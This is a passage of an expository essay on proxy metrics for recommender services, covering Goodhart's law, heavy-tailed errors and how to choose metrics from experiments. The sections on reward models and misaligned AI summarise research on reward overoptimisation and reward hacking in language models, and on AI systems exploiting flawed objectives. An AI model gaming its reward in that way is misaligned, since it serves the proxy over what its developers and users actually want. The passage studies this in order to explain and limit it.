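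Users' answers to direct questions differed from the money values. For TikTok, 33 per cent of users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60 per cent would have paid to remove it from campus. For Instagram, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it and 46 per cent would have paid. The answers need not match, because a four-week deactivation on one campus differs from a world without the platform, but the estimated share of users who are trapped depends heavily on which question is asked.

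The 2026 brief describes the same experiment and is not a replication. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that other age groups may respond differently and call for research on the wider population. The problem is probably weaker for a film service, because members can enjoy a film alone. Still, some might subscribe mainly to keep up with friends' conversations about a new series, and retention would count them as satisfied.

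### Watch time, surveys and other signals

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Suppose a misleading video gets 100 clicks but people leave after ten seconds, while an honest one gets 60 clicks and people stay for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks, but the honest one gets 300 minutes of watch time, compared with about 17.

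According to YouTube's account, which Cunningham and colleagues cite without figures, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. The change probably improved the proxy, but watch time is still a form of engagement. Videos that people abandon score lower, but an extra hour that people value counts the same as one they regret.

Platforms also use signals that depend less on passive behaviour. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues thought that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking an item or following its creator, usually predicted long-term retention better than passive ones. Some platforms have paid people to rate the quality of items, or have trained models to do it. Others look for items that appeal to people who normally disagree, and these items tend to be of higher quality.

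Platforms can also learn from what people reject. Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. The share of posts that people described as worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. But on most platforms only a few per cent of people use these controls, and some do so strategically, for example by reporting posts they want hidden from others.

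The most direct signal is a survey about a particular item. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Because few people answer, platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. These predictions are also a proxy, and a weak one for any single person and item.

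With the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the service could use surveys in a way that needs far fewer answers. It could ask a sample of members how many episodes they had meant to watch and compare this with the number they watched. In the example above, meaning to watch five episodes and watching six would imply a p of 0.5. The service should not simply try to minimise this regret, since people who never open the service have none, but it could use the answers to decide how far to trust viewing time as a metric.

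Surveys have faults that more answers would not fix. Small changes in wording can affect the results, and workshop participants often found large differences between answers to whether people liked a post and whether it was good for the world. On five-point scales most people answer four or five, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose its question to get a convenient answer. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

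Broader survey questions about well-being measure something closer to the goal, but they rarely detect an effect. Ranking changes typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test needs about 6,400 answers in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and 160,000 to detect one of 0.01, by the sample-size formula given earlier. A null result in a smaller survey is therefore weak evidence that a change did no harm.

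### The case for trusting behaviour

People give up time or money for what they choose, but almost nothing to answer a survey. They may say in a survey that they want documentaries because they would like to be the sort of person who watches them, while the comedies they watch on Friday nights may give them the rest they need. A service that overrides members' choices to give them what they really want has to know what that is, and it could easily be wrong.

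Returning to a service is better evidence of its value to users than staying on it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person's reflective side decides whether to come back, so someone who keeps returning must expect some benefit. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. In experiments in 2020, people given a mostly chronological feed spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. Several platforms reported that the effects of engagement ranking on retention lasted for months or years, which is hard to explain by momentary impulse alone, though habit could contribute.

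What a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. The evidence from TikTok and Instagram does not show that choices are meaningless, because Bursztyn and colleagues relied on choices too. They offered students an option that the market doesn't, which was for everyone to leave together. A renewal shows, at best, that a member prefers staying to leaving while everyone else's habits remain the same.

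Behavioural data and surveys are most useful together because their errors differ. If a change raises viewing time, renewals and the share of members who say their evening was well spent, a single impulse or a badly worded question is unlikely to explain all three. If viewing time rises while reported satisfaction falls, the service has reason to investigate before launching the change.

### When people adopt the metric as their goal

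All of these comparisons assume that members' values stay the same while the service measures them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how this assumption can fail through what he calls value capture, in which people replace their complex values with a simplified metric. In Neth's summary, Nguyen objects that the metric distorts what they care about.

Suppose the video service starts showing members how many films they have watched this year. A member who joined to see good films begins to enjoy watching the number rise. She chooses short films over long ones and finishes films she dislikes so that they count. Her viewing time and renewals look good. If she is asked in a survey whether she is satisfied, she may honestly say yes, because she now wants a high number and the service is helping her get it.

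In the examples of impulse and the collective trap, the user wants something the log doesn't record, but a well-designed question could reveal it. Here the member's behaviour and her answers agree. The service would need to know what she valued before the counter appeared, and someone would have to decide whether her old or new values should count. Values can also change for the better. The counter might lead another member to explore films he would never have tried, and he might later be glad.

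Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that proxies are bad overall, because they let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. A member who wants to see more foreign films may find a simple count helpful, as long as she would still skip a film she'd watch only to raise the count.

An A/B test could detect some of the change. The service could show the counter to a random half of its members, then compare the films each group chose and the reasons members gave. But the test would not show which group was better off, because each group would judge its choices by the values it now had.

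## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard

The number of films a member watches may be a fair sign of how much they enjoy the service until someone tries to raise that number. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about British monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

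The psychologist Donald Campbell described a related problem at about the same time. The more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's example was achievement tests, which can be good indicators of what pupils know under normal teaching. When teachers aim at the scores, the tests become worse indicators and the teaching suffers. Campbell's law is broader than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure.

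Neither law covers how quickly the damage occurs, or whether performance on the goal gets worse or merely stops improving. Both depend on why the proxy and the goal diverge.

### How the link between proxy and goal breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | On the video service |
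|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also selects for lucky errors | The recommender with the most hours in a test was partly lucky |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship doesn't hold | Two hours' viewing suggests a good evening, but eight may suggest insomnia |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy without raising the goal | Starting episodes automatically adds hours but not enjoyment |
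| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the metric | Studios paid by the hour pad their series |

An extremal failure can occur because a model is too simple. Suppose an evening with h hours of viewing is worth h − 0.1h² to a member. Members in the logs watch for one or two hours, which are worth 0.9 and 1.6, so an analyst might conclude that each further hour adds 0.7. By that rule, eight hours would be worth 5.8, but they are worth 1.6, the same as two hours. An extremal failure can also occur because the relationship itself changes beyond a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which relates to height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere than within it.

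A service that only chooses among existing recommenders can have regressional and extremal failures, but a causal failure requires an intervention. For example, pupils' scores on two tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, both scores may rise, but each predicts the other less well.

Adversarial failures require a second party. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. The team described earlier would be doing something similar if it raised seven-day engagement by sending a notification every seven days.

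Of these failures, only the regressional one is unavoidable, since every inexact measure contains some error. Its size can be calculated.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a service tests many recommenders, and each one's score M is its true value V plus an independent error e. Both V and e follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a recommender scores 4, its value and its error add up to 4. The two have the same distribution, so neither is expected to be larger than the other, and each is expected to be 2. The expected value is therefore half the score. More generally,

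E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

The table shows what happens when the service launches the recommender with the highest score.

| Recommenders tested | Expected top score | Expected value of the top scorer | Expected value of the truly best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Testing more recommenders always helps, though each extra one adds less. The winner's true value is on average half its score, so the gap between the two grows from 1.1 with ten candidates to 2.3 with 1,000. A team that knows the two variances can correct for this by halving the winning score.

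The team can also measure more precisely. If it tests each of 1,000 recommenders four times and averages the results, the variance of the error falls to a quarter, and the winner is worth about 2.9. If it instead used those 4,000 tests to try 4,000 recommenders once each, the winner would be worth about 2.6.

These figures assume that the error has nothing to do with the value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If a is the variance of V, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, the expected value for a high score m is approximately

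m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They consider only cases in which value varies more than error, where the result is always positive. Otherwise it can be negative. Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, perhaps because the worst films have the most enticing titles. The multiplier is −0.5 / 2 = −0.25, so a film that scores 4 is expected to be worth −1. The score was never a good proxy here, because it was negatively correlated with value before anyone selected on it. A team could discover this by measuring the value of a random sample of films.

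### When a few errors are enormous

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a proxy hard depends on the tail of its error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. In some settings, though, a few errors are far larger than the rest, perhaps because a bot inflates the viewing figures for one film.

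To see why, suppose one film is worth 0.9 and another 0.4, and the service promotes any film whose score exceeds a threshold. The better film can exceed it with an error 0.5 smaller than the other film needs. The table shows how many times more likely the better film is to be promoted under three types of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the exponential error has a mean of 0.5, and the chance that the power-law error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^2.5.

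| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 134 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | About 140 million | 2.7 | 1.1 |

With normal errors, raising the score threshold increases the better film's advantage. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same, so a higher threshold is no more selective for value. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the threshold rises, because a film can score 10 only with a huge error, and a film that needs an error of 9.6 is almost as likely to get one as a film that needs 9.1.

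Suppose the service has many films, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the bar rises, the average value of the films that clear it approaches 1 under normal errors. Under exponential errors, the average reaches 0.66 when the bar is at 1 and stays there as the bar rises further. At a bar of 1, 43 per cent of films clear it. Under power-law errors, the average rises at first but eventually falls back towards 0.5, the average for films picked at random.

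Even the power-law case is therefore no worse than having no metric, as long as the errors are independent of value. The service loses what it could have gained by selecting moderately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when the goal is bounded and large errors are common. A metric with a 0.9 correlation to the goal is safe for selecting the top half of candidates, but no fewer. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. When errors are normally distributed, the limit doesn't apply and stricter selection always helps.

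Value can have a heavy tail too. If a few product changes are worth far more than all the others and the proxy's errors have a thinner tail, the most valuable changes usually get the highest scores. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the errors had the thicker tail but were small relative to the spread of values, and score and value became negatively correlated only among roughly the top one in four million candidates.

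Outcomes can be worse when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but the worst candidates are the most likely to have enormous errors. As the selection threshold rises, the expected value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example in which low-value candidates tend to have large errors. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter if the error's density falls as the cube of its size, and to an eighth if it falls as the fourth power. Thinner tails do more damage in this example, so the thickness of the tail is not enough to predict the effect of selection.

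The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, "weak" means that score and value are no longer correlated among the top candidates, and "strong" means that the correlation has turned negative. In the 2025 paper, "weak" means that expected value stays below its maximum, and "strong" means that it falls to its minimum. The 2025 paper also calls normally distributed errors "benign", because the correlation fades but value keeps rising. The case with evenly spread values and power-law errors is therefore strong under the 2024 definitions but weak under the 2025 ones.

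El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that changes its users. A user's taste drifts towards what the recommender has already shown them, but the metric is calculated as if this drift were slower than it is. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the metric and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that scored highest on the metric had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539.

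They do not present this as strong evidence about real systems. In their model, an exact match to the user's taste is worth 100,000 points in a single round, a miss of 0.01 is worth about 9,000 and a miss of 0.1 about 100, so small errors in the metric lead to very large losses. Still, a correlation of 0.8 looked reassuring but did not prevent a poor result on the choice that mattered.

### Features that nobody measures

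Optimisation can also do harm without any random error, by taking limited resources from whatever the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this continues until every unmeasured feature reaches its minimum. The multitask model of teachers and test scores also describes effort moving to what is measured, but here the optimiser has no reason to stop partway.

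In their model, people care about several features of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any feature is better but uses up resources. Suppose the optimiser has settled on an outcome in which an unmeasured feature is still above its minimum. It could lower that feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The proxy would go up, so the first outcome can't have been the proxy's optimum.

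Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, and the squares of the four scores can sum to at most 100. If revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, the total value is 18.8. Moving resources towards the measured features helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four scores are 5. Fully optimising the proxy raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each but cuts the other two scores to zero, so the total falls to 14.1.

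Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the unmeasured features to their minimum is not always bad, so they prove a second theorem that gives a condition for serious harm. The condition is that, for any chosen level of value, the set of feasible outcomes at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. When this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any given level, provided that some unmeasured feature can fall far enough.

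Neth makes two criticisms of this theorem. The first is that unmeasured features may not be able to fall far enough. He shows this with a small example, which could describe a video service dividing its budget between the smoothness of its app, x, and the quality of its films, y. Both are at least 0, and the budget requires

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True value is the sum of two features, x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Each extra unit of either feature takes twice as many resources as the one before, and compactness holds.

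At the proxy's optimum, y is 0, so 2^x = 19 and both x and the total value are about 4.25. Splitting the budget equally gives the highest possible total value. In that case 2^x = 2^y = 10, so each feature is about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64.

Whether the service ends up worse off depends on where it starts. The table is for a service that spends any spare money on the app before cutting its film budget.

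| Stage | x | y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After spending the spare money | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Proxy's optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Start at (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After spending the spare money | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy's optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A service that starts at (3, 3) loses 1.75 by optimising the proxy fully, while one that starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25. Even for the second service, most of the damage happens in the last stage, which raises the proxy by only 0.25 but lowers film quality by two units.

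Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level. For example, rescaling x + y to run from 0 to 1 would not change the ranking of outcomes. Optimising the proxy would still lead to the same suboptimal outcome, but compactness would no longer hold. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the scale used to measure value as well as on people's preferences.

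He proposes two replacements. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every outcome with the highest possible value has at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then can't reach the best outcome, because it drives every unmeasured feature to its minimum. The example satisfies Minimal Balance, since its best outcome has a film quality of 3.32.

Neth uses a second condition, Actual Balance, to show when the service would do better to stay at its starting point, which Minimal Balance doesn't imply. Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured feature starts above its minimum and every feasible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. No feasible outcome with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

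These conditions explain the example better than compactness does, and they need only a ranking of outcomes. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion. It requires the present outcome to be better than any in which a certain unmeasured feature is at its minimum, and the first theorem guarantees that optimisation ends with that feature at its minimum. The condition is useful because it turns a vague worry into a question managers can discuss, namely whether they would accept the worst possible films in exchange for the smoothest possible app.

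The theorem also describes only the end of the process, not how long the decline takes or how far value rises beforehand. It assumes that the optimiser controls the unmeasured features and gains resources by reducing them, whereas a model that only reorders a fixed catalogue can hide good films but can't make them worse.

### Reward models

Language-model training was an early setting in which researchers could measure how value rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. They then optimise a language model against the reward model's scores. One method, best-of-n sampling, is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

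In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a proxy reward model is optimised hard. Having people judge every stage of optimisation would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

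"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. The curves of gold score against divergence changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the gold score could be predicted. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence.

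The true objective in these experiments was a model, so a falling gold score showed that the proxy model's scores had diverged from the gold model's. People's ratings of the answers might have started to fall earlier or later than the gold score.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that answers also get worse at high divergence under direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem persists without a reward model because the comparisons are still a proxy for what people want.

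Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of comparison data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With N comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain is no more than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pN)})

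where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part that depends on K fits the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 candidates. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the gain can be at most 3.4σ. Choosing perfectly among 1,000 candidates gains about 3.2σ.

The part that depends on N, the number of comparisons, determines the divergence beyond which further optimisation cannot raise the upper limit on the gain. With 300,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so the limit stops rising at a divergence of 8.7, where it is 4.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by only about 4 per cent.

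The bound explains why gains level off, but it doesn't show that they reverse. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to generate up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. This is good evidence for how performance depends on the data, though the judge was again a model.

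The assumption that rewards are normally distributed also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a language model can stay close to the original model and still get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a low true reward. Limiting divergence therefore does not always prevent this failure.

### When optimising a proxy is safe

Some incomplete proxies lead to the best possible outcome. In another of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y, the budget requires x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Suppose neither feature can fall below 0. Optimising the proxy puts the whole budget into y and gives the highest possible value, 10. The unmeasured feature, x, falls to 0, but this does no harm because a unit of y is always worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the budget. Diminishing returns make such cases less common. For example, the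 first improvement to an app may be worth more than better films, but the hundredth probably isn't.

A proxy is also safe if the optimiser can't affect anything else that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the unmeasured features stay constant and the proxy values the measured ones correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in value. A streaming service could let an algorithm shorten the time a film takes to start, as long as engineers check that it doesn't lower the picture quality. It is difficult to know which other features need checking.

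Optimising a proxy slightly can be safe even when this affects features the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true value rises near the starting point if the proxy includes the features that currently add the most value per unit of resources and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. The guarantee ends once the ranking of features by value per unit of resources changes. Neth objects that finding the most valuable features requires a measure of true value, which people lack.

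Random error does limited damage if it is bounded and independent of value. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and no error can exceed 0.5, so the highest possible score is 1.5. Any candidate that scores at least 1.4 must have a value of at least 0.9. Average star ratings have bounded errors, while counts of views or clicks can be inflated almost without limit, so ratings are safer to select on in this respect. But if fans of bad films give inflated ratings, the error is no longer independent and the guarantee fails.

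Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never fully achieves its stated objective and that the stated objective never fully captures what developers want. Since the resulting gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, they consider it plausible that strong optimisation works against the developers' goal by default. They say nobody can tell in advance at what point this will start, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

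They are right that the tail results don't give engineers a stopping point, because finding one would require knowing how the error is distributed, and so observing the true value. The claim about the default is less well supported. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat how common heavy tails are in practice as an open empirical question. Where errors are independent of value, a heavy tail usually removes the benefit of selection but does not make the system work against its developers. Outcomes are worse than chance only if error is also linked to low value, and the theorems don't show how common such links are.

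In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also give conditions under which strong optimisation is catastrophic, but they find a safe range of capability. In their model, a designer gives an AI system a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. A system that acts at random does little harm because it lacks the skill to bring about an extreme outcome. A sufficiently capable system finds the outcome with the highest proxy score, which is likely to be disastrous unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still produces valuable results.

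Their result applies where most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing compared with the present, so a powerful system aiming at slightly the wrong target is likely to lose nearly everything. An AI system running an electricity grid, one of their examples, might meet that condition, but a recommender that can only rearrange a few thousand films doesn't, because members can still search for something else or cancel even if the order is the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective.

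## How to choose a metric when the goal is hidden

Designers who find a flaw in an objective can replace it, but they need a way to compare possible replacements. Because a video service never observes user value, the usual methods rank proxies by how well they would have predicted a north star metric, such as retention, in past experiments. These methods can help designers find a proxy that predicts retention better, but they can't show that retention is the right goal.

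Some teams don't need a proxy. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics*, by researchers at Google and Harvard, advises trying a better experiment first. A larger or longer test, or one limited to users the change affects, may detect the effect on the north star metric directly.

### Sensitivity against agreement

A proxy should change detectably in ordinary experiments and move in the same direction as the north star. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* measures sensitivity as the share of past experiments in which a metric changed significantly. It measures agreement as the correlation, across experiments, between the short-term effect on the metric and the long-term effect on the north star. More sensitive metrics tend to agree less with the north star.

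Suppose metric A changes significantly in 30 per cent of experiments and has a correlation of 0.4 with the north star, while metric B changes significantly in 10 per cent and has a correlation of 0.7. A team could reasonably choose either. It can discard a third metric that changes significantly in 10 per cent of experiments and has a correlation of 0.4, because A is more sensitive and has the same correlation. The metrics that remain after all such eliminations form the Pareto front. The method searches weighted averages of existing metrics to find this front, and the team picks one proxy from it.

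The Google paper *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* compares proxies by a single number, the proxy score. This table from the paper shows 1,000 simulated experiments, where "no change" means no statistically significant change.

| Short-term result for the proxy | North star fell | No change in north star | North star rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 34 | 203 | 3 |
| No change | 15 | 571 | 5 |
| Rose | 0 | 93 | 76 |

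The score is the number of experiments in which both metrics moved in the same direction minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, all divided by the number in which the north star moved. Here it is (34 + 76 − 3) / 133 = 0.80.

The score leaves out the middle column. If a team launched all 169 changes that raised the proxy, the north star would rise significantly in only 76 of them. Some of the other 93 may have real benefits too small to detect and others may be useless, but the score does not distinguish between them.

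Google's researchers built a proxy from more than 300 experiments on a recommendation system, with daily active users as the north star, and tested it on over 500 later experiments. The proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star and had a proxy score of 0.72, compared with 0.41 for the short-term north star. It never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term north star, although the researchers had seen such opposite movements in under 1 per cent of experiments in other analyses. When the north star showed no significant change, launching based on the proxy would still have raised the north star on average, which partly answers the worry about such cases.

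Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine sensitivity and agreement in one formula. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the north star:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. The noise variance halves when the number of users doubles, so the best proxy for a small experiment may not be the best for a large one.

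They tested this on 307 experiments from a recommendation system. The most sensitive of three hand-picked metrics moved significantly in 37 per cent of the tests but had a proxy score of only 0.22, while the least sensitive moved in 6 per cent and scored 0.61. A mixture with fixed weights moved in 18 per cent and also scored 0.61. Letting the weights depend on the size of each test raised the score modestly, to 0.67, and left the sensitivity unchanged.

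Even the best mixture had a quality of only 0.30. If true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a proxy of that quality gets the direction of the effect right in about 60 per cent of experiments, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Many of the wrong calls would involve tiny effects, so they would do less harm than the percentage suggests.

### Mixing a proxy with the north star

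A service that observes retention at the end of every test doesn't have to choose between retention and a proxy. Chou proposes deciding by a weighted average of the measured effects on both. The team launches a change if this average is significantly above zero, and it chooses the weights that would bring the largest total gain in the north star over many experiments. For experiments that are large enough, the best weights are approximately proportional to

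(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω / n)⁻¹ Γ

Σ contains the variances and covariance of the true effects across experiments, and Ω contains those of the two outcomes among individual users. n is the number of users in each group, and z is the cut-off for significance. Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the north star. Dividing the results by their sum makes the weights add up to 1.

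In Chou's simulation, true effects have a variance of 1 for the proxy and 0.01 for the north star, with a covariance of 0.08, so their correlation is 0.8. Among users, the variances are 25 and 16 and the covariance is 8. With z = 1.645 and 1,000 users in each group, the multiplier on Ω is 3.706 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.00741. The matrix to invert then has these entries:

- proxy: 1 + 25 × 0.00741 = 1.1853
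- north star: 0.01 + 16 × 0.00741 = 0.1286
- the two together: 0.08 + 8 × 0.00741 = 0.1393

Since Γ is (0.08, 0.01), the weights are in the ratio

- proxy: 0.1286 × 0.08 − 0.1393 × 0.01 = 0.0089
- north star: 1.1853 × 0.01 − 0.1393 × 0.08 = 0.0007

The proxy therefore gets about 93 per cent of the weight. For any n, the same steps give it a weight of 8.89 / (6.00 + 0.0036n). The table also lists each metric's quality, calculated with the formula that Tripuraneni and colleagues use.

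| Users in each group | Quality of the proxy | Quality of the north star | Proxy's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 users in each group, random error in the north star's measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.18, almost twice the typical true effect of 0.1. The proxy's error is 0.22, compared with a typical true effect of 1. With 20,000 users, the north star's error falls to 0.04, which is small enough to detect typical effects. The extra users improve the proxy little because its main problem is imperfect agreement with the north star, which a larger experiment can't fix.

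The proxy still matters at a weight of 0.11, because the weights apply to effects in their original units and a typical true effect on the proxy is ten times as large as one on the north star. Even with 20,000 users, a typical effect on the proxy moves the blended score by about 0.11, while a typical effect on the north star moves it by 0.09.

A stricter significance level shifts weight towards the proxy, because only precisely measured effects can pass the test. With 5,000 users, tightening the one-sided level from 5 to 1 per cent raises the proxy's weight from 0.37 to 0.54.

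Relying on the proxy alone becomes riskier as experiments get larger. Suppose a change has no effect on the north star. With Chou's parameters, a team that launches on any significant rise in the proxy would launch it 28 per cent of the time with 1,000 users in each group and 45 per cent of the time with 20,000. The proxy often moves for reasons unrelated to the north star, and a larger experiment detects these movements more reliably. A team that used only the north star would make this mistake 5 per cent of the time, regardless of the experiment's size.

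Chou applied the rule to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60 per cent of the versions had a significant effect on clicks and 25 per cent on plays. Netflix's groups were far larger than those in the simulation. Below about two million members in each group, the rule put all the weight on clicks. Clicks got 52 per cent of the weight at five million members, the median size, and about 10 per cent at 25 million.

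According to the fitted model, the blend would earn at least as much as either metric alone at every size, and more than either once both metrics have some weight. This is partly true by construction, because using one metric alone is a special case of blending. The best blend therefore can't do worse if the estimated variances and covariances are right, but only later experiments can show whether they are.

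### How shared noise imitates agreement

The blending rule requires the covariance of true effects, but past experiments provide only measured effects. The errors in those measurements are often correlated because a service measures both metrics on the same people. If a treatment group happens to contain more keen members, it will show more viewing and more renewals even if the new recommender has no effect.

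Sigerson and colleagues describe how to see this by randomly reshuffling which group each user belongs to in the records of old experiments. These placebo experiments have no true effects, yet the measured effects on one metric still appear to predict the effects on another. A team that used this pattern to choose a proxy would learn what keen members have in common, but nothing about what product changes do.

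A simulated example by Tripuraneni and colleagues shows how large the error can be. The true effects on a proxy and the north star each have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2. The noise has a variance of 0.02 for each metric and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between the measured effects is then

(0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02) / (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.53

Running more experiments of the same size would only bring the estimate closer to 0.53. Making each experiment ten times as large would lower it to 0.28, which is still above the true value. The example is exaggerated, as Tripuraneni and colleagues say, but many of their real proxies had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

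*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) makes this mistake. It splits 14 million records from an advertising trial into 50 random slices and treats each slice as an experiment. Across the slices, effects on an early measure based on visits had a correlation of 0.42 with effects on conversions, and the paper counts this as evidence that the measure is reliable. But random slices of one trial all have the same true effect, so the correlation can come only from noise.

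Splitting each experiment removes the shared noise. The analyst randomly divides the users of every past experiment into two halves, each with its own treatment and control groups. The halves have the same true effects but contain different people, so their errors are independent. The analyst then compares the proxy's effect in one half with the north star's effect in the other.

In the example, the covariance between the halves is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 on average, which is the true value. Correlating the halves directly would give 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04, because each half has only half the users and so twice the noise variance. The variances must therefore be estimated across the halves too. The covariance of the proxy in one half with the proxy in the other gives its true variance, 0.01, and the same method works for the north star. The corrected correlation is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2.

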